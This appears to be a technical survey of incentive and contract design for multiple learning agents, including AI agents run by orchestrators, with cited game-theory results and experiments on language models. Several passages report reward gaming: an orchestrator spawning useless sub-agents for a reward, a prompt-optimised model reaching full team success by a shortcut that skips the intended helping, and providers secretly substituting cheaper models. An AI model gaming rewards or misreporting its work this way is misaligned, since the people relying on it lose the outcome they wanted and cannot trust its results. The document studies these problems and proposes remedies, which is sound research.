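People who train agents often add rewards for progress, because an agent that receives a reward only at the end may take very long to discover what earned it. Such additions can backfire if the agent learns to collect them without finishing the job. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues proposed in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives each state of the environment a score Ψ, called its potential, and adds the following amount whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

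F(s, s′) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards that come one step later. When the discounted additions are summed over T steps, the intermediate scores cancel and leave γ^T Ψ(s_T) − Ψ(s₀). If all final states have the same score, say zero, only the starting score remains. The agent cannot change that, so shaping leaves its best policy the same.

The cancellation works separately for each agent in a group. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, each agent's payoff shifts by a constant that doesn't depend on the joint policy. No agent gains or loses a reason to deviate, so the good and bad equilibria all stay the same. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping, credits this 2011 result to Devlin and Kudenko. *MARS-RA* (2026) reports that they extended it in 2012 to scores that change during training.

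Suppose the bonus is 2.2 and the designer can see when A has put in its effort. She gives that state a score of 3. With no discounting, A receives 3 when it makes the effort and loses 3 when the project ends, so if B shirks, A still nets 0.1 from working and 0.55 from shirking. If the designer let A keep the 3, joint shirking would no longer be an equilibrium, but she would then be paying for effort rather than shaping.

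No other kind of shaping can avoid this limit. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that added rewards leave the equilibria unchanged in every game if and only if they have the potential-based form. A designer therefore has to choose between additions that are safe in every game and additions that could remove an unwanted equilibrium.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium agents reach, because the reward for progress comes before the deduction and changes what they try early on. *SAT-MARL* (2020) summarises earlier work as showing that shaping can move performance in any direction, depending on the setting and the scores. In terms of the table above, shaping may change the starting point but not the threshold.

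### Rewarding agents for each other's success

A designer can change the equilibria by making agents care about each other's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If each player instead receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

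*Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) covers a problem closer to the two-task project. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making just one agent care about its partner's reward could raise the chance that the group learned to cooperate.

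The two-task project suggests an explanation. If each agent has a bonus of 2.2 but A counts B's bonus as well as its own, A responds as if its bonus were 4.4. A therefore works whatever B does, and B learns to work for 2.2. A, the prosocial agent, plays the role of the first-ranked agent in a ranking scheme, but the principal pays only 4.4 in total instead of more than 6.

This does not extend to large teams. With ten tasks and bonuses of 2.2, an agent that counts all ten bonuses responds as if its own bonus were 22, far below the 1,024 it would need to work when the others shirk. Making all ten agents prosocial does not help, because each would still shirk if the others did. A common reward removes joint shirking only if working is worthwhile for an agent when nobody else works.

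A self-interested agent that plans ahead can also get its partner to work. At a bonus of 2.2, A can keep working while B still shirks. A loses 0.45 per project at first, but B eventually learns that working earns it more, and A then nets 1.2 instead of 0.55. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* describes a general result of this kind. Under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can earn on average nearly as much as if it could commit to a strategy in advance. But someone has to design that player, and it needs enough information about the learner's payoffs.

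### Steering from outside

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider an outside mediator who watches no-regret learners play the same game repeatedly and can pay them but not fine them. She wants them to play a particular equilibrium, and she wants her average payment per round to shrink to zero.

Suppose all payoffs in the original game lie between 0 and 1. The mediator pays each agent that follows the plan a small reward α if everyone else follows it too, and 1 + α if anyone else departs from it. As in k-implementation, the larger payment covers the most that an agent could lose by following the plan when others don't. Following the plan is then better by at least α in every round, whatever the others do, so agents that learn to keep their regret low move towards it. As they learn, the mediator pays 1 + α less and less often.

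Choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing the margins in the ranking scheme. A larger reward makes agents learn faster but costs more once they have learned. Let n be the number of agents, T the number of rounds and R(T) the limit on each agent's total regret. Zhang and colleagues set α = √ε with ε = 4nR(T)/T, and prove that the average payment to each agent and the distance from the intended play are both at most 2√ε. For two agents, each with total regret of at most √T, this bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million. They did not try to find the best constants, so actual learners may do much better.

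A mediator with a fixed total budget, however large, cannot guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues prove this with learners that play any equilibrium of the current game for many rounds and then return to the bad one whenever it is an equilibrium. To move them away from it, the mediator has to offer payments that they can collect, and she can afford this only a limited number of times. These learners satisfy the no-regret condition but behave rather perversely. For agents that adjust gradually, a temporary payment may be enough. In the two-task project with bonuses of 2.2, the mediator could reward effort until both agents worked more than 82% of the time and then stop, and they would keep working without the reward.

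Steering is harder when the mediator sees only part of what the agents would do. Zhang and colleagues show this with an n-player stag hunt. Part of the difficulty is that in some rounds a player chooses between stag and hare alone, and stag then earns nothing. In other rounds the players choose in turn, and the first to choose hare ends the game.

If everyone plays hare, the mediator has to pay someone to try stag. Paying for stag in rounds where a player chooses alone would be expensive, because those rounds also occur in the good equilibrium and she would have to keep paying. She could instead pay a player that opens a joint round with stag and sees the next player choose hare, which never happens once everyone cooperates. But a given player opens joint rounds only 1/n as often as it chooses alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2, and no fixed limit on payments per round works for every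 such game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering is possible, though the guaranteed progress is slower.

The mediator also needs to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by letting her learn the payoffs from how the agents respond to different payments. The number of rounds she needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. She still has to observe the agents' actions, so neither method applies directly to a principal who sees only whether a project succeeds.

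### The smallest change that makes an equilibrium unique

Someone who can change the rewards may prefer to do so once, before play begins. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change that makes a chosen behaviour the only equilibrium. They require uniqueness so that players arrive at the intended behaviour whichever method they use to solve the game.

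Their results cover two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For a one-stage game, the target is the only equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold. First, each player must be indifferent among the actions it is meant to use and strictly worse off with any other. Second, a matrix built from the payoffs of the actions in use must be invertible, which is possible only if both players are meant to use the same number of actions. The algorithm first solves the problem without the second condition, which standard methods can do, and then adds a small random change to the payoffs, which makes the matrix invertible with probability 1.

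If each player is meant to use only one action, the second condition always holds, so strict incentives are enough for uniqueness, unlike in the two-task project. Each player also gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so players cannot get stuck in one that is worse for both. The method solves a different problem from coordination failure, and extending it to games with complements would require more than strict incentives at the target.

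### Guarantees over every equilibrium

Computer scientists who study contracts often accept a fraction of the best possible result if they can compute it quickly and guarantee it. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, each agent can choose among several tasks, and the principal pays it a fixed share of what the project earns. Their main guarantee applies when rewards are submodular, meaning that a task adds less when the agents have already done more of the others. A fast algorithm then finds a contract under which every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the principal at least a constant fraction of the best she could get under any contract in any coarse correlated equilibrium. The fraction does not depend on the number of agents or tasks.

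The proof starts from a contract with a good equilibrium and multiplies the agents' shares by a number γ greater than 1. In every coarse correlated equilibrium, the project then earns at least ½(1 − 1/γ) of what it earned before, so doubling the shares preserves at least a quarter. If the project earned much less than that, the agents would have left valuable tasks undone. Because of diminishing returns, those tasks would still add most of their value, and with a doubled share some agent would do better by always performing its part of the original plan.

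Doubling is impossible if the agents already receive more than half the income, so the algorithm then drops some of them. If one agent receives more than three quarters of the income, the algorithm contracts either with that agent alone or with everyone else. Otherwise it splits the agents into two groups, keeps the more valuable one and raises its shares by a sixth. These steps make the guaranteed fraction small. In a companion theorem that compares the best coarse correlated equilibrium with the best pure one, the weakest case preserves only 1/112 of the principal's profit. Such constants come from the proof and are a poor guide to typical results.

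Submodular rewards make the agents' efforts substitutes, so if each agent can only work or shirk and effort is always costly, the principal gets the intended outcome in full without paying extra. The theorem is most useful when agents can choose among several tasks, because an agent might then do different tasks from those the principal intended and so reduce the value of its colleagues' tasks.

The guarantee fails for a slightly broader class of reward functions called XOS. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) defines an XOS function as the maximum of several additive functions. For example, there may be several rival plans, of which only the most successful counts. An agent that joins a plan that is behind then adds nothing until enough others join it too. Dütting and colleagues note that for these rewards no contract can always secure a constant fraction, even if agents play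 only pure Nash equilibria.

When agents' actions are complements (supermodular rewards), the theorems compare only the best equilibria. If each agent can only work or shirk, the principal gets no more from the best coarse correlated equilibrium than from the best pure one. The result does not cover the worst equilibria.

The ten-task project shows that no constant fraction is possible there. Suppose success is worth 40 to the principal. If she could trust the agents to coordinate, she would pay 20 and keep 20. Without that trust, she would have to promise one agent more than 1,024 and would lose money on every success. With public bonuses, the most she can guarantee herself is 40/1,024, or about 0.04, which she gets by offering none. With N tasks and a success worth 4N, she would keep 2^(N − 1) times as much with trust as she can guarantee herself without it.

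Some complementarity can make even the best equilibrium hard to find. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, study "ultra" rewards, which allow certain forms of complementarity. They prove that the worst-case ratio between the optimum and any fast algorithm's result grows at least exponentially with the number of agents. For submodular rewards, they improve the known approximation factor from 258 to 3.287, so a fast algorithm can guarantee about 30% of the optimum. This figure assumes that the agents play the equilibrium the principal intends.

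### Assuming how agents choose

A principal can also predict a single equilibrium and design for it. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a neural network that takes a description of a contract problem and produces payments. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the agents will respond. To get one prediction per game, they assume that the agents play the correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads play most evenly over the possible outcomes.

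They argue that this makes the contracts more robust, because the principal's profit is highest at an extreme point of the set of equilibria and the assumed equilibrium lies towards the middle. The method therefore avoids the most optimistic prediction, but it does not guard against the worst one.

In the two-task project with bonuses of 2.2, the highest-entropy equilibrium has both agents working 48% of the time, only one working 21% and neither working 30%. If success is worth 12 to the principal, she would expect to keep about 5.1, compared with 3 without bonuses. Agents that learn gradually would instead settle on both working, which leaves her 7.6, or both shirking, which leaves her 1.9. From most starting points they would settle on both shirking, leaving her worse off than if she had offered no bonuses.

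Thoma and colleagues tested the method on random two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player. When they used the prediction network to judge the contracts, the principal's profit rose by 0.25 on average under correlated equilibria, and 79% of the contracts did her no harm. When they computed the equilibria with an exact solver instead, the gain fell to 0.05 and the share of harmless contracts to 52%. Under coarse correlated equilibria, the gain fell from 0.33 to 0.20. They suspect that the network that designs the contracts had learned to exploit errors in the prediction network, and suggest continuing to train the prediction network on the games that the contract network produces.

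## Can orchestrators of AI agents use these schemes?

Many people who want AI agents to cooperate give work to models that someone else has trained, or hire agents that someone else owns. Whether a ranking scheme could help them depends partly on what they can offer as payment and how much it costs them to offer more.

| Who sets the rewards | What a payment is | What a larger payment costs |
|---|---|---|
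| A designer who trains a group of agents | A number in the training objective | Distorted behaviour and noisier learning |
| An orchestrator who assigns work to finished agents | A promise in the prompt, or extra compute | Nothing for points, but compute has a price |
| A platform that hires other people's agents | Money for the owners | The money itself |

A limited search found no experiment that tried a ranking scheme on AI agents in any of these settings. Researchers have tested shared rewards, payments that depend on everyone's actions, and extra reward terms. Any conclusion about ranking schemes drawn from their results is an inference.

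### Rewards in training

A designer can give each of five AI agents a training reward of 100 for a success worth 100, because the rewards are only numbers. A firm cannot promise five employees 100 each, since it would owe 500 for the same success. In a project with five tasks, each shirker might halve the chance of success, and effort might use 1 unit of compute. If the other four agents shirk, an agent that works raises the chance of success from 1/32 to 1/16. This adds about 3.1 to its expected reward, more than the 1 unit its effort uses, so joint shirking is not an equilibrium. All the agents get the same reward, equal to the true value of success, so it does not distort what they learn.

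The same method fails if success is worth only 20. A lone worker gains about 0.6, less than the cost of its effort, so joint shirking remains an equilibrium even though joint work would produce 20 at a cost of 5. Under Winter's formula, the designer could give one agent a reward of slightly more than 32 and leave the others at 20. Once that agent works, a second agent's effort adds 1/16 to the chance of success. That gain is worth 1.25 to the second agent, more than the cost of its effort, so it works too. Each additional worker increases the gain from effort for the remaining agents, so they also work.

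The ranking scheme would then distort only one agent's behaviour. That agent would use a unit of compute to raise the chance of success by as little as 3.1 percentage points, although this is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 5 points. Once the others had learned to work, the designer could lower that agent's reward to 20, because joint work is an equilibrium at that reward.

Noise is a more serious problem. With a reward of 33.6, the first agent gains an average of only 0.05 from working while the others shirk, and that gain comes from rare large rewards. If the agent compared averages, it would need about 40,000 projects with each action before the typical sampling error fell to 0.05. A reward of 64 would reduce this to about 360 projects. An employer who pays real money has good reason to keep the margin small, but a designer who only sets training rewards should probably make it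 large.

### Escaping an unwanted work pattern

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces Agent Swarm, a system in which a model divides a complex task into parts and has up to 100 sub-agents work on them at the same time. The orchestrator learns when to create sub-agents, and the company had to correct an unwanted behavior in it through training.

During training, the orchestrator can settle into doing all the work one step at a time, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "serial collapse". Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating sub-agents. That reward alone could have taught the orchestrator to create useless sub-agents, so Moonshot also rewarded subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduces both rewards to zero over training.

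This resembles a temporary payment that moves agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one. But Moonshot kept the sub-agents fixed and trained only the orchestrator, so the orchestrator did not have to anticipate another learner's behaviour. Serial collapse is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it, rather than a failure to coordinate. Moonshot avoided the coordination problem by training a single decision-maker, much as Winter's employer does by giving all the tasks to one agent. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so it is hard to tell how much the extra rewards contributed.

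*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a similar approach. Its orchestrator gets a reward for a correct answer and further rewards for using the required format, making varied and parallel calls, and being efficient.

Rewarding a visible pattern, such as running many sub-agents at once, may produce the pattern without its benefits. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures how many sub-agents different models run at once as orchestrators and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

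Free-riding does occur when several language models learn together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the approach to a problem and another does the reasoning. The paper measures an agent's contribution by how much its steps change the reasoning that follows. After joint training, the reasoning agent contributed substantially less than the planning agent, an imbalance the paper calls laziness. The system's score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

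That fall was three problems, so it is weak evidence that laziness does harm, although training would normally be expected to raise the score. The pattern also differs from joint shirking, because one agent kept working. If either agent can solve many of the problems alone, their efforts are partly substitutes, and a ranking scheme would be the wrong remedy. Rewarding each agent for what it adds would work better.

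### Promises to finished agents

An orchestrator that uses already trained models can write "you will receive 32 points if the project succeeds" in a prompt. The orchestrator gives up nothing by promising points, but the promise works only if the model acts as though points mattered to it.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how current models respond to such rewards in a game with two equilibria. Each of two agents has to choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and doing so costs it 0.10 plus the 0.35 it could have earned by answering an easy question. An agent that finds the unsafe option can post a warning. Both agents then choose, and they share a team reward if both pick the best safe option.

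Assuming that the agents pass on warnings and use them correctly, Malenfant derives the following payoffs.

| | The other agent helps | The other agent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent that helps gets** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **An agent that does not help gets** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to help, but also for neither to help. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should help only if it thinks the other is at least 90% likely to help. With five agents in a ring, each would have to think that every other agent is at least 97% likely to help. The cooperative equilibrium is better for everyone, but these thresholds make it risky.

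Malenfant had each model play both sides. The table shows the results for four leading commercial models and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, with 45 games each.

| Model | Decisions to help | Games in which the team succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 90% | 78% |
| **Muse Spark 1.1** | 51% | 22% |
| **Nemotron-3 Ultra** | 44% | 20% |
| **Fable 5** | 27% | 0% |

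Of the 14 models with publicly available weights, including Nemotron, 11 succeeded in less than 2% of games. Some models often gave answers in an invalid format (only about half of Fable 5's answers were valid), so not every failure was a decision to withhold help.

GPT-5.6 Sol thus reached the good equilibrium without any extra payment, so an orchestrator using it in a similar task would not need a ranking scheme. Given the other results, however, an orchestrator cannot assume that every capable model will do the same.

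### Do models respond to their own pay?

In another test, Malenfant scripted the partner to always help, then varied the model's share of the team reward. A self-interested agent should help once its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of helping. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below this threshold and always helped just above it. Across the same threshold, Nemotron went from helping in 0 of 405 decisions to helping in 404 of 405. For these two models, a promised reward is a precise way to influence behaviour.

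Other models often helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of decisions and Fable 5 in 98%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misunderstood the offer. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. A larger bonus can do little to motivate an agent that would help anyway.

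This experiment tests only part of what a ranking scheme requires of agents. The last agent in the order has to work when it knows the others will, and the models faced a decision of this kind. An agent in the middle also has to infer from a colleague's high bonus that the colleague will work. The experiment didn't test this inference because the models' partner was scripted. Malenfant cites an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu in which more deliberation brought language models closer to equilibrium predictions. This gives some reason to think that capable models could make the inference.

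A ranking scheme for the two-agent game would be simple if the orchestrator could reward helping directly. An agent that helps when the other doesn't is 0.45 worse off than if it hadn't helped, so a payment of slightly more than 0.45 would make one agent help whatever the other does. The other agent would then gain 0.05 by helping, so it would need no payment. A bonus that depended only on the team's success could not make an agent help whatever the other does, because one agent's help can't make the team succeed if the other doesn't help.

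An orchestrator gives up nothing by promising points in a prompt, so it has no reason to save points by ranking the agents. It could promise every agent enough to make it work even if no other agent does. But the agents may have little reason to believe that the points are worth anything, and agents that remember nothing between tasks cannot learn whether an orchestrator keeps its promises. If the orchestrator promises extra compute instead, it gives up a real resource, and the agent can benefit only if it has a use for the compute.

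### Success without the intended work

The theory assumes that the principal knows every action the agents can take. Malenfant shows how an agent can violate this assumption. He used GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. With Muse Spark 1.1, GEPA raised the team's success rate from 22% to 100%, but the rate of helping fell from 51% to 0.3%.

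In the game's original version, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. The new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best, so the agents no longer needed each other's help. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to visible value, and to zero when he made the lowest-valued option unsafe.

Calculating the smallest bonuses that make helping the only equilibrium would not have prevented this, because the shortcut was an additional action that earned the team reward without the burden of helping. Malenfant's remedy is to test the agents on sets of games that look the same but have different unsafe options, and to reward helping only when it improves the result in every game in the set. After this training, Muse Spark 1.1 helped every time and its teams always succeeded in all three versions of the game.

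### Agents that belong to others

Economic theory applies most directly to a platform that hires outside agents, because the agents' owners care about money. Each owner chooses the model and how much compute it gets, so "effort" here mostly means spending.

Current pricing offers little incentive. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that providers usually charge by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text that a language model processes. Neither price depends on whether the work succeeds. A platform would have to persuade providers to accept payment for results before it could offer them different bonuses.

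An orchestrator may also be unable to tell what it has bought. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that can secretly use a cheaper model than the client expects. The client can run a cheap but imprecise check on the answers, then decide whether to pay for a closer inspection. In one example, a better model costs the provider 1 more and is worth 2 more to the client, but the client needs an inspection costing 1 to tell the difference. The extra payment and the inspection together use up the whole benefit.

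Random inspections would be cheaper. In theory, the client could reduce their cost almost to zero by inspecting less and less often and paying more and more, as with the red and white cards. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they also study clients that cannot commit to a probability of inspection, or that cannot pay more after an inspection than without one.

Their model has only one provider, so it doesn't address coordination. The most relevant experiment with several agents is in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024). It uses the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do better if each collects only its own colour. Agents that learn independently usually fail to cooperate.

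In work by Ivanov and colleagues, a principal observed both agents, recommended an action to each, and learned payments that made following the recommendation best whatever the other agent did. This applies k-implementation, in which payments can depend on everyone's actions. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under the learned payments, to represent agents a platform might encounter but had not designed.

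The new agents followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations, and their combined reward came close to the best possible. The payments totaled just over 30% of that reward. When the researchers paid the same total as a fixed proportion of the combined reward, the agents did much worse, because this paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

The 30% is probably not the extra cost of making cooperation the only equilibrium. Self-interested agents don't keep cooperating in this game without payments, so a principal would have to pay for cooperation even if she trusted them to coordinate. In theory, there is no extra cost when payments depend on everyone's actions. The experiment supports such payments for learning agents when the principal can see what they do, but it did not test ranking schemes.

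Owners who can see each other's terms may also object to unequal pay. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2026) calls a contract fair if no two team members would gain by swapping their shares of the project's income, once everyone has adjusted their effort. For work with diminishing returns, the best fair contract sets a common minimum share and pays more only to agents who need more. It can earn the principal up to about 1.445 times as much as the best contract with equal shares.

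Winter's bonuses fail this test. In the two-task project, if the agents swapped their bonuses of 4 and 2, both would still work and the lower-paid agent would keep 3 instead of 1, so it has reason to envy the other. But with diminishing returns, the better-paid agent in a fair contract would stop working after a swap, leaving the other with less to share in.

### What the orchestrator can see and keep secret

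An orchestrator can often log which tools an agent used, how many tokens it produced and which files it changed. If the orchestrator can infer effort from these logs, it can pay for effort directly, which largely removes the extra cost that Winter found.

But a log may record activity without showing whether it was useful. In Malenfant's game, the small model Gemma-2-2B paid for information in 78% of its decisions, but the information was successfully passed on and used only 9% of the time. Paying the model for each query would have rewarded it generously for little useful work. Moonshot's concern about useless sub-agents is another example. Logs are most helpful when the orchestrator can also check whether each part of the work is sound.

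An orchestrator can easily keep contracts secret if it writes a separate prompt for each agent, but this is hard if the agents share a workspace. If agents can show each other their contracts, private bonuses no longer save money. The private lottery also requires agents to know and believe the odds. An orchestrator that writes every prompt could state false odds, and a trained model usually has no way to check them.

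To use a ranking scheme, an orchestrator must also know how the agents' efforts combine. If there are five tasks and an agent that shirks still completes its task half the time, the first agent needs a bonus of 32. If the probability is 40%, the bonus must be about 65. An orchestrator that assumed 50% when the true figure was 40% would therefore offer the first agent about half the necessary bonus, and the guarantee would fail at the first step.

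The most important number is how much one agent adds when all the others shirk, which is almost never observable in a well-run project. An orchestrator can measure this more easily than an employer can, because it can tell the agents to do poor work and observe the results. To measure the first agent's contribution to within about 20%, it would need roughly 2,300 trials with that agent working and as many with it shirking. This is feasible for short tasks but expensive for long ones.

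### Copies of one model

The theory assumes that each agent chooses separately. If the agents are all copies of one model, they might make the same choice, so the only realistic outcomes would be that all of them work or all of them shirk. In the two-task project, an agent that was certain of this would work for any bonus above 4/3, because the project is certain to succeed if both agents work and succeeds one time in four if both shirk.

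Malenfant's figures suggest that copies of a model share a tendency to help but do not always choose alike. At four costs of helping, rising from 0.20 to 0.35, GPT-5.6 Sol helped in 78%, 80%, 70% and 44% of decisions. If its two copies had chosen independently, both would have helped in 61%, 64%, 49% and 20% of games. The teams succeeded in 58%, 67%, 49% and 20%. For Claude Opus 4.8 at the same costs, both copies would have helped in an average of 23% of games if they had chosen independently, and the teams succeeded in 23%.

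This comparison is an inference from his published rates, and success only roughly indicates that both copies helped. He also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary between runs. With less variation and identical prompts, copies would make the same choice more often.

An orchestrator can therefore estimate a model's tendency from a few dozen trials but should not expect the copies to agree in any particular run. If each of five copies works 90% of the time, all five work in only 59% of projects.

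Helping is not an equilibrium at costs above 0.15, because a self-interested agent would do better to let its partner help and not help in return. Sol still helped in most decisions until the cost passed 0.30, the point at which two agents that help are no better off than two that don't. It may have expected its partner to act as it did, or it may have been trying to raise the team's score. Either way, the usual calculation would overstate the bonus needed to get Sol to help.

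### A pipeline of five agents

Suppose five agents produce a market report. One finds the data, one cleans it, one analyses it, one draws the charts and one writes the text. A mistake at any stage ruins the report, which is otherwise worth 100 to the orchestrator. Careful work costs an agent's owner 1 more than quick work, which is right half the time. The agents have different owners who care about money, so the bonuses are real payments.

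The table gives the lowest total payment for several arrangements, calculated from the models described earlier. As before, where the stated payment would leave an agent indifferent, the actual payment is slightly higher.

| Arrangement | Total bonuses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Public ranking: 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2** | 62 | Owners respond to money and can follow the order |
| **Private lottery** | 25.8 | Owners know the odds but not each other's bonuses |
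| **Instructions and 2.46 each** | 12.3 | Each owner thinks every other agent is at least 90% likely to work carefully |
| **Visible work and 2 each** | 10 | Each agent can tell whether those before it worked carefully |
| **A bonus of 2 for each sound part** | 10 | The orchestrator can check every part |

An orchestrator that chooses the public ranking keeps 38. It does not need to know what the owners expect of one another, and it is protected even if an earlier project went badly for them. Instructions do not give it this protection, because a platform cannot order an outside owner to spend more on compute. An owner that updates its model can also change the agent's behaviour overnight, and past trials are then little help in predicting the next project.

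The case for relying on instructions is that 62 is a lot to pay. With bonuses of 2.46, the orchestrator keeps 87.7 if every agent works carefully and an average of 2.7 if none do. On average, it does better than under the ranking scheme if the agents coordinate on careful work at least 42% of the time. Even if each agent independently worked carefully only 70% of the time, the orchestrator would keep slightly more than 38 on average.

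The case is stronger when agents work in sequence, as they already do in a pipeline. If each agent can see whether the earlier ones worked carefully, a bonus of slightly more than 2 each is enough. The last agent works carefully if all the others have, so the fourth can count on it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The bonuses total just over 10, and no agent has to trust that the others will happen to choose the good equilibrium.

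Winter's contracts for sequential work would reduce the total to about 6.6, with only 1.03 for the first agent, because a shirker would cause everyone after it to shirk. But AI agents may not respond this way. If the later agents work regardless, as Fable 5 mostly did, the first agent lowers the chance of success only to 1/2 by shirking, so a bonus of 1.03 is too small to get it to work. The higher bonus of just over 2 is safer because it is enough whether later agents shirk in response or work anyway.

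Monitoring costs 10 plus the cost of the checks, so it is cheaper than the public ranking if checking each part costs less than 10.4. If the logs show careful work directly, the orchestrator can pay each agent 1 for it, or 5 in total. It could also read each agent's log one time in ten and pay 10 when it finds careful work. The average payment would be the same, but the orchestrator would read only a tenth of the logs.

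An orchestrator that runs some of the agents itself can also instruct them to work carefully, require particular steps and test the result before it hires anyone. If it runs three of the five agents and can rely on them, the two outside owners face the original two-task project. The orchestrator then spends 3 on compute for its own agents and 6 on bonuses to guarantee that both owners work carefully. Bonuses of 4 would be enough if it trusted the owners to coordinate.
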